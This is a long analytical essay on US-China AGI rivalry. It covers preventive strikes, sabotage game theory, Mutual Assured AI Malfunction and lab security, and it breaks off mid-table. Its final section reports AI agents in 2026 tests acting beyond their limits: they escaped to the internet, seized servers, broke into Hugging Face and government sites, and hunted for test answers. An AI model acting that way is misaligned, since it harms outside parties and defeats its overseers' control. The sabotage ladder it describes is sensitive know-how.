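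Stokes recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington could halt a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The options he thinks officials should consider include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, even before China has finished it. Officials would have to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event the week after publication, he said the Pentagon and the NSA should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

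William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called the idea "the height of recklessness". He objected to striking data centres on the basis of how China might or might not use them in future. The Council on Foreign Relations had made a similar objection to an Israeli attack on Iran. The objection is stronger in China's case because China has nuclear weapons and the danger is harder to define.

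Stokes himself gives some of the best arguments against a strike. He writes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, and that might prove unworkable. AGI may also arrive without a clearly observable moment, so a president could find it hard to tell when China was close enough to justify an attack, or whether it was already too late. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether the greatest danger lies in that ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

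Stokes does not seem to think Chinese labs are easy to enter. He notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets. He also doubts that AGI is the central goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, though it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leader commits to the race in 2026. The difference matters because the case for a preventive strike is weaker if the rival is not trying to build what the strike is meant to prevent.

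Planning for a strike can alarm a rival even if nobody intends to carry it out. The public recommendation is for an exercise, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) described it as a proposal to attack. A Chinese official who read only the summary would think that an influential American institute was calling for war. One who read the report carefully might still wonder why Washington needed to know which data centres to hit. A natural response would be to protect the data centres better, which could make American planners more worried that they were losing their chance to strike.

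### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

In March 2026 Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that a state at war will treat a foreign company's computers as a military target, even in a third country. Network security does not protect data centres from such attacks. They are large and cannot move, and some American ones are within range of hostile missiles and drones. A government that judged its AI secure because no hacker had got in would be overlooking this risk.

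Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Iran was already under attack, so it was retaliating rather than acting preventively. As far as is publicly known, it was not trying to slow a training run at an American lab. Neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already fighting the United States, so the strikes added less risk than a peacetime attack would have. An American strike on a data centre in China would start a war between two nuclear powers.

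### Sabotage as the equilibrium of a game

Sabotage short of bombing may be easier to start. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. In Root's first version, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone.

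Invented payoffs show what this result depends on. Suppose that successful sabotage is worth 2 points to the attacker and costs the victim 3, and that every attempt costs the attacker 0.5 in effort and risk of exposure. If sabotage of the rival succeeds with probability *q*, attempting it is worth 2*q* − 0.5. If the rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *h*, the expected loss from it is 3*h*. Both sides prefer sabotage when *q* is above 25%. Compared with a world in which neither state attempts sabotage, each would then get the following:

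| What each government believes | Value of its own sabotage | Loss from the rival's | Total if both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs are open (*q* = *h* = 70%) | +0.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| All labs are secure (*q* = *h* = 20%) | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Paired confidence (*q* = 70%, *h* = 10%) | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, neither government gains from sabotage, so two governments that know their labs are secure have no reason to attempt it. The dilemma therefore comes partly from poor security, and better protection on both sides could remove it.

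Paired confidence has the opposite effect on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know they would be better off if both stopped. In the third row, each government expects to gain 0.6 from mutual sabotage, so it has no reason to want an agreement. But if both labs are in fact open, each government loses 1.2.

The error also weakens deterrence over time. In textbook theory, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each punishes the other for cheating. With the payoffs in the first row, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough if each state values the next round at least 43% as much as the present one. With those in the third row, no such threat works, because a government that expects to win the exchange does not fear it. This cooperation also depends on each side noticing cheating, which is difficult when sabotage looks like an ordinary technical failure.

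Root is less hopeful about repetition and finds that it intensifies competition in his model. Competition also intensifies when he adds destabilising "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

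The conclusion of a game like this is partly built into it, because whoever chooses the payoffs decides whether sabotage is worthwhile. The infrastructure cases suggest that the real downside of sabotage may be greater than the invented 0.5, since the United States and China have gained access to each other's networks but, as far as is publicly known, have not used it to cause serious disruption.

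Kokotajlo's team has since described the agreement it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the 2025 scenario, warned of a "really scary status quo" in Axios' *First look* (2026), which reports a call for the two countries to undertake a "verified slowdown". If each government believed its own labs secure and the other's open to attack, both would probably refuse such a deal, because each would expect to do better without it. Verification might correct their mistake if it exposed weaknesses in their own labs, but it would also let each government see inside its rival's labs.

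### Hidden access and failed bargaining

Rendall and colleagues see other dangers besides hidden intrusions that leave both sides expecting to win. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments might disagree about who was ahead even without hacking. In a crisis, leaders might also have to decide quickly while facing huge amounts of AI-generated data, and third parties could add deception of their own.

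James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why neither government would simply correct the other's mistaken belief that its own labs are secure. States have private information about their strength and reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Hidden access to a rival's labs is an extreme case, because a state that proves it has access is likely to lose it.

Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a fight, while B thinks A's chance is 30%. A will reject any settlement worth less than 70% of the stake minus the harm it expects from fighting. B will concede no more than 30% plus the harm it expects. They can settle only if the harm they expect adds up to at least 40% of the stake. If each expects harm equal to a tenth of the stake, no offer will satisfy both, but if each expects a nuclear war that would do it more harm than the whole stake is worth, there is always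 a settlement that both prefer.

When each state believes its own labs are secure and its rival's are open to attack, governments are therefore more likely to reject a compromise and turn to sabotage, which seems to carry little risk, than to choose open war. War could follow later if the sabotage went wrong. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be most willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also fear that an AI race could tip a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into war.

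A government that believes its rival's labs are open to theft can also have less reason to attack, because it expects to copy the rival's next model. Rendall and colleagues note an argument that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders discuss action against Taiwan with new urgency in August 2027, when their last spy is gone and they know they will have to train their own models from then on.

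## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month before *AI 2027*, proposes keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that the United States and China can each disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, and that both should keep this ability and accept their own vulnerability. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

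Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if each government believes that its rival could sabotage its labs. If each instead believes that its own labs are secure and its rival's are open to attack, both would lose the restraint that MAIM relies on but would still be tempted to sabotage.

### Who deters whom, and from what

Hendrycks and his co-authors want each state to deter the other from seeking a "strategic monopoly", a lead in AI so large that the rival could not resist even with nuclear weapons. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times the pace of a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

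A rival would have reason to stop such a project both because it might succeed and because its makers might lose control of it. Deterrence usually means threatening to punish an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a state threatens to disable the project before its makers can finish it. This is a threat of preventive attack in the sense used here.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

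| Rung | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads staff messages and gets into personal devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, quietly degrades training runs, makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Hacks data centres or their power plants so that they visibly fail, deletes code |
| Physical strikes | Attacks data centres or their power plants with weapons |
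| Wider hostilities | Strikes many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, stealing a model's weights counts as covert sabotage, even though the victim's model keeps working. A commenter who defended the proposal online explained that theft serves the purpose of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But a spy agency might regard the same theft as routine, so the two governments could disagree about how far they had escalated.

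Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any state could shield a project of this size. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in during construction. Hacking would be easier than bombing. They say one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and training runs are so unpredictable that engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

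Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because good defences could have tempted one side to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither state will fortify its AI projects. They also want both governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build better cyber weapons so that neither needs to use missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help each side tell a recursion from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and report only whether a site complies, to protect the owner's secrets.

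*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI labs be secure enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, but not try to stop the most capable states. That would take years of extreme effort. According to the paper, Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and a lab that removed them would drive much of its talent abroad. The paper also predicts that such strict security would make sabotage more likely.

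*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proposers, describes MAIM to general readers partly as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the vulnerability is meant to be fully mutual.

### What a government must believe about itself

Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, and that a bid its rival disables leaves it 40 worse off than if it had never tried. If the rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *h*, the bid is worth

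100(1 − h) − 40h.

The expected gain is negative when *h* is above about 71%. If *h* is really 80%, a government that knows this expects to lose 12 and holds back, but one that thinks its labs are secure and puts *h* at 20% expects to gain 72 and goes ahead. If the rival is just as confident, it will make its own bid and try to sabotage this one, expecting no serious reply, so MAIM would lead to sabotage without deterring either bid.

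American warnings about lab security are fairly encouraging for MAIM, but they mostly concern theft, so a president who accepts them may still think the next model is safe from sabotage.

Covert sabotage does little to correct a state's belief that its own labs are secure. If engineers blame a failed training run on their own methods, their government learns nothing about its exposure and has no new reason to hold back. An unnoticed attack can therefore slow one project but can't deter the next. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that leave few signs.

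Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in March 2025 that MAIM might not deter even a government that knows its labs are exposed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes their argument that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. In the calculation above, the 40 would fall to zero, and the bid would be worth making unless sabotage was certain to succeed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, made a similar objection.

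Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a state determined to go ahead, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Its rival could start with mild attacks to show growing alarm, and could reserve its worst threats for the riskiest methods, giving the state a reason to choose safer ones. They doubt that any government expecting all this would go ahead. The reply is reasonable, since spending on protection and wasted research would keep the 40 above zero, but slowing a state down achieves less than deterring it.

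Threatening to sabotage AI labs in return also does little to deter the country that is behind, because it has less to lose. Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, compares the exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Deterring that country would take a threat to something besides its AI labs, and it might not believe its rival would carry out such a threat over a minor attack.

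### A settlement neither side would accept

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to cooperation, because wary rivals would sign only agreements that they could enforce. Such an agreement would be harder to reach if each state believed its own labs secure and the other's open to attack. The earlier example of failed bargaining also applies to mutual sabotage. Each side gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning and expects harm worth a tenth of the stake. If the stake is 100, each side demands at least 60, and the two demands add up to more than the stake. If each side put its chances at 0.5, it would accept 40, leaving room for a deal.

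Paired confidence can produce the figure of 0.7 directly. Let *q* be the chance that a state's sabotage works and *h* the chance that its rival's does. If only one side's sabotage works, the state with the undamaged lab wins. If both or neither work, the odds are even. The state's chance of winning is then

q(1 − h) + ½[qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)] = ½ + ½(q − h).

A state's estimate of its chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two labs' exposure. A state that rates the rival's lab 60% exposed and its own 20% exposed puts its chance of winning at 70%. If both labs are really 60% exposed, each state wins half the time and receives 40 on average, after turning down settlements that would have given it 50.

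With these costs, a deal exists as long as each state thinks its rival is no more than 20 percentage points more exposed than itself, so slight overconfidence doesn't prevent one. Fear of escalation can also make a deal possible where there would otherwise be none. If each state saw a 1% chance that the contest would become a war costing it 1,000, it would add 10 to its costs and accept 50, which is just enough for a deal. But sabotage looks attractive partly because it seems unlikely to lead to war, so confident leaders may ignore that 1% chance.

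### Why the rivals do not correct each other

Because states have reasons to bluff, as Fearon argued in 1995, only proof of access would convince a rival that its labs were exposed. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), an article on the hacking of nuclear command systems, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explain that proving hidden access usually means losing it, whereas a state can test a nuclear missile publicly without making its missiles less useful. Hidden access can therefore help a state win a fight but does little to prevent one, because the victim may go on taking risks without knowing that its defences have failed.

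A state could hint at its access instead, as Chinese officials may have done at the 2024 meeting in Geneva, but the Americans there still had to guess what the remarks meant. A state with several ways into a rival's labs might reveal one of them, but the rival would then search harder and might find the others.

A government can correct its own mistake more easily by ordering its own hackers to attack its labs and report the results to the leadership. Mueller recommends this kind of test. In the example above, these tests would be enough without any help from the rival. If each government learned that its own lab was 60% exposed, its estimated chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and it would accept 40. The difficulty is political, because the testers would have to report bad news and private labs would have to let them in.

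### Whether rational leaders could stay so confident

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that mutual optimism cannot by itself lead rational leaders to war if either side is able to secure peace. Each side learns something from the other's willingness to fight. If state B refuses a fair settlement, state A should consider what B knows, and might suspect that B has a way into A's lab. A then lowers its estimate of its own chances in a fight, and B reasons the same way about A. They cannot both go on thinking that fighting is the better choice.

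In the hypothetical crisis over the blockaded strait, each delegation saw that the other offered very little. Each could have used this reasoning to ask whether the other also thought it had a hidden advantage.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the result depends on either side being able to secure peace. In ordinary bargaining, one state makes an offer and the other can reject it, so a rational state may gamble on a low offer. Suppose A does not know whether B has hidden access to its lab. If B has none, it has a 30% chance of winning and will accept 20 out of 100. If B has access, it has a 70% chance and will accept no less than 60. B will accept an offer of 60 in either case, which leaves A with 40. An offer of 20 leaves A with 80 if B accepts, or with a contest worth 20 to A if B refuses.

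If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B has no access, the low offer is worth 62 to it on average, so A makes that offer and accepts a 30% risk of a contest. A's reasoning is sound given its belief, but if its counterintelligence was too optimistic and the chance is really 20%, the low offer is worth only 32 on average and leads to sabotage 80% of the time.

Sabotage of AI labs is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model. A state can begin sabotage without anyone's consent, and its rival cannot secure peace alone once the hacking has started. If the sabotage is secret, the rival also sees no refusal to settle that it could learn from. Fey and Ramsay's argument is stronger in an open crisis, where each side can watch the other bargain.

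### Seeing what the rival is building

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither state could reliably tell when to act. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better methods had made up for fewer chips. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many labs. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough.

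Arnold also describes a spiral much like Schelling's, in which each side's fear of sabotage gives it a reason to strike first. Closer spying might help, but the access needed to watch a lab also lets a spy steal from it. Arnold still thinks MAIM is a necessary starting point.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are partly right, since the two countries would spy on each other anyway. But a state that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work, so announcing the threat could reduce visibility further unless it came with inspections.

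### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven things that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear line that nobody may cross, visible attacks, a known attacker and retaliation that is almost sure to succeed. They find that AI deterrence lacks some of these and may lack the rest. AI improves by small steps, so a rival would struggle to say which step crossed the line, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja also report Abecassis's argument that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

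Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that most projections have it taking months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by shutting down the American power grid.

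The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone can see a blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as *fully* autonomous research, so a lab whose staff still approved each experiment would not meet the definition, even if AI systems did nearly all the work and the approvals took a few seconds. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether such a lab had started a recursion.

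Hendrycks and Khoja also say that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced. In their account, a state disables a threatening project without waiting to be attacked, so MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor a known attacker. But deterrence then depends more on what the government being deterred believes, because an overconfident government that can at least learn from retaliation that its labs are exposed may learn nothing from an anonymous attack.

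### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND group's doubts that the threat is believable. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, creating what the RAND group called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

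Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of retaliation could deter sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that accepting American dominance in AI was less risky than sabotage. Sabotage might also fail, and even if it destroyed a data centre, the owners could rebuild it or move the training elsewhere.

These objections apply more to missile strikes than to quiet sabotage. Spoiling one training run does not require hitting hundreds of sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that military hackers would prepare such attacks whatever the official policy. Quiet sabotage is therefore the easiest threat for states to carry out, but a rival may never learn that it happened.

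A government must also fear its rival's AI enough to risk a war over it. In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right, and a state facing perfect missile defences could smuggle bombs in. If he is right, the lead that MAIM is meant to prevent would be worth much less than its proposers think. Rehman's group also called the threat to sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They expect opinion to move their way as officials come to understand superintelligence.

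Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, and advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AI's military promise. He also notes that China might be content to let the Americans make advances first and then copy them. A Chinese government with that plan would have a reason not to sabotage American labs and to protect them from sabotage by others.

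### When secure labs leave only missiles

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the danger is that a state protects its AI project too well for rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that ignored warnings and hardened its labs would confirm its "belligerent intentions". A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable.

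A lab that had just found a Chinese intruder would want better security, but Beijing could not easily tell whether the lab was protecting itself from thieves or preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller observes that a state can't maximise both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. He adds that deliberately keeping the American AI industry vulnerable would be hard, because it is large, has a lot of redundancy and is mostly privately owned.

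Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. This could happen because large projects will probably have much better protection than today's labs, and might use many AI systems to find and fix their own flaws. A government relying on such threats might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular data centre and fire on it. The same danger would arise if only one side's labs were secure, or if sabotage still worked but did too little damage.

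That case may resemble the present one. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they work closely with a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If so, China could sabotage an American project quietly, while the United States would have to choose between accepting a Chinese breakthrough and bombing the Chinese project. An American government that overrated its hackers would discover late that these were its only options, as the fictional president does in *AI 2027*.

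But better security would also remove the option that leaders find easiest to choose, covert sabotage. As an invented example, suppose that while labs are open to attack, half of all serious crises lead to sabotage, and one such operation in a hundred ends in war. The risk of war is then 0.5% per crisis. If leaders fire missiles at secure labs in only one crisis in a hundred, but half of those strikes end in war, the risk is the same. Secure labs are safer if leaders are more reluctant than that to use missiles. They probably are when both states have nuclear weapons, and Burdette and Demelash also judge preventive war over AI unlikely. But a government that expected its rival to dominate the world within months might be less reluctant.

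Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another limit, unrelated to security. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a dangerous project will eventually not need a giant data centre that rivals could sabotage. They conclude that MAIM could delay the most advanced systems but not stop them for good. They do not rule MAIM out, because both it and a race would risk nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is larger.

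### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to cripple, including by hiding, spreading out and hardening AI sites. He argues that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would institutionalise the first strike.

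Mazarr's case depends on a slow transition. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no state could gain total dominance at a single moment and none would have to act before that moment passed. If a recursion compressed ten years of progress into one, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep. Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough between countries that trust each other so little.

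Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry more robust and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. A government following this strategy would not need to know how exposed its rival's labs were, so it would be less affected by a mistaken belief that they were open to attack. It would still need an honest view of its own labs' security.

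Wildeford and Delaney sketch a harsher alternative, which they call risky. The United States would harden its labs, threaten massive retaliation for sabotage and deliberately make its progress hard to assess. That secrecy could leave a rival unaware that the labs were secure. The rival might then attack them, fail, and bring on the retaliation that both sides wanted to avoid.

Mazarr hopes that greater confidence will reduce the incentive to attack. But a government's confidence in its own labs is not enough, because it can encourage an attack when combined with a belief that the rival's labs are vulnerable. To reduce the incentive, both governments need to know that both countries' labs are secure.

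### In which order to harden

The bargaining example shows why the order matters. Suppose that an open lab is 60% exposed and a hardened one 20%, and that a contest still costs each side 10:

| What has happened | Least that A accepts | Least that B accepts | Left over from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs are open, and both governments know it | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A has hardened openly | 60 | 20 | 20 |
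| A has hardened in secret | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Both have hardened openly | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Both have hardened in secret | 60 | 60 | −20 |

If both states secretly strengthen their labs' security, each will be right that its own lab is secure but wrong that the other's is open to attack, and no settlement will satisfy both. Both states can therefore hold these beliefs when their security is good as well as when it is bad. The resulting sabotage would mostly fail, but a failed attack can still reveal hostile intent.

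If only A hardens and B knows it, a deal exists, though B may get as little as 20. The danger comes earlier, while A is still hardening, because B could still win 40 by fighting and A cannot bind itself to be as generous once its lab is secure. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and Barak felt the same pressure over Fordow. An attacker's closing window suggests that A could reduce the danger by hardening quickly and quietly, but the third row shows the harm in staying quiet afterwards, so A would do better to announce the result once the work is done. A defender gives up less by doing this than an attacker does by showing its access. It could, for example, let outsiders confirm that a serious test attack failed, without publishing how the defences work.

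The safest first steps help a lab recover without making its owner look ready to dominate anyone. They include offline copies of code and models, spare computing capacity and better ways of tracing an attacker. Mueller says that most such measures pose little threat to a rival. They also reduce the pressure on leaders who have just found an intruder, by letting them restore the lab before deciding how to respond. Both countries could then harden their labs at about the same time, with enough openness for each to see what the other had done.

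How a rival interprets stronger lab security also depends on how close AI seems to automating its own research. While that still seems distant, the rival can treat a government's new defences as an ordinary precaution against thieves. When a project is about to reach that point, the rival may see the same defences as a bid for dominance and believe it has one last chance to stop the project.

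## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and the US–China incident channel

A government that finds an intruder in one of its AI labs will probably assume that someone sent it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. If American agents broke into a Chinese lab or ministry in the same way, or Chinese agents into an American one, the victim would have to judge whether the break-in was deliberate, even though no official had intended it.

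### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in order to measure the agents' full ability, and the agents went online to look for material that would help them pass the test. The company's later technical report and Hugging Face's disclosures show what each side knew at the time. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
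| Around 26 May | A team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
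| 16 July | | Announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Investigates a new alert on its own systems and sees no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and tells the company | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them |
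| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face caught the intruding agents within about two days but did not learn whose they were until nine days after they got in. OpenAI first saw agents reaching the internet without permission about eight weeks before it realised that they had entered another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the agents had been passing messages to each other, or what that meant.

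Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents on behalf of METR, an institute that measures what AI systems can do. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Within a day, the two companies agreed on who was responsible, helped by being in the same country and already doing business together.

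Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, so the earliest break-in may have happened more than three months before the disclosure. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the Australian case, an American company's software entered a foreign government's system without orders, although that government is a close American ally.

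### Alarms that staff explained away

These delays should make any government less sure that its labs are secure, because a professional spy would have given OpenAI's staff far less to notice than its agents did. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions against Hugging Face over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and a week earlier they had used an internal server so heavily that it stopped working.

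OpenAI's alarms went off on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the staff who answered them misjudged how serious the problem was. The German naval staff made a similar mistake when they explained away each warning that Enigma had been broken. A lab catches an intruder only if an alarm sounds and somebody understands it. If alarms sound for 90% of intrusions and staff recognise half of those, the lab catches 45%, but a manager who had tested only the alarms would think it caught 90%.

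The Hugging Face case is only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI would catch a foreign spy, because staff expect to see hacking in a hacking test and would probably have taken the same alert more seriously if it had come from the servers that store model weights. But a spy who knew this could hide among the tests. The agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems without even seeking the company's secrets.

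OpenAI published most of this, so it may affect the two governments' beliefs differently. American leaders have less reason to think their labs are secure, which makes paired confidence less likely on their side, while Chinese leaders have more reason to think American labs are open to attack. If Chinese labs have had similar accidents, the public is less likely to hear of them, so China's leaders could learn more from the news about American weaknesses than about their own.

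### A visit that no government ordered

As of 15 November 2026, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, still treated a US–China incident involving AI agents as hypothetical. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

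Stray AI agents add to Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma the possibility that an intruder's purpose has nothing to do with the victim. In the hypothetical crisis over the blockaded strait, the code on B's training server might belong to an agent from A's lab that was trying to pass a test. B's leaders would have little reason to think of this explanation, and even less reason to believe it if A suggested it.

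Even observers with good records disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that they were cheating by looking online for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, judged that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). None of these accounts describes an attempt to do harm. But OpenAI and METR's investigators could study the agents' own reasoning, and Carreira gave his view after OpenAI had confessed, whereas a rival government would have only its own server logs and a strong suspicion.

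An intrusion that nobody ordered can also do damage. The agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face. If an agent from an American lab copied a Chinese lab's unreleased model, China would lose the same secret as in a deliberate theft, and its leaders would want to know who else had the copy.

Some intrusions would be neither ordered nor entirely accidental. Spies already use AI to run much of a hacking campaign, as the group that misused Claude in 2025 did. An agent ordered to break into a ministry might also break into a lab because it had found a way in. The government that sent it could truthfully say that it had not ordered the attack on the lab, but it would have to admit to ordering the one on the ministry.

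### The Robot Insurgency game

RAND put American players in a similar position before any of these incidents became public. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading.

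Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
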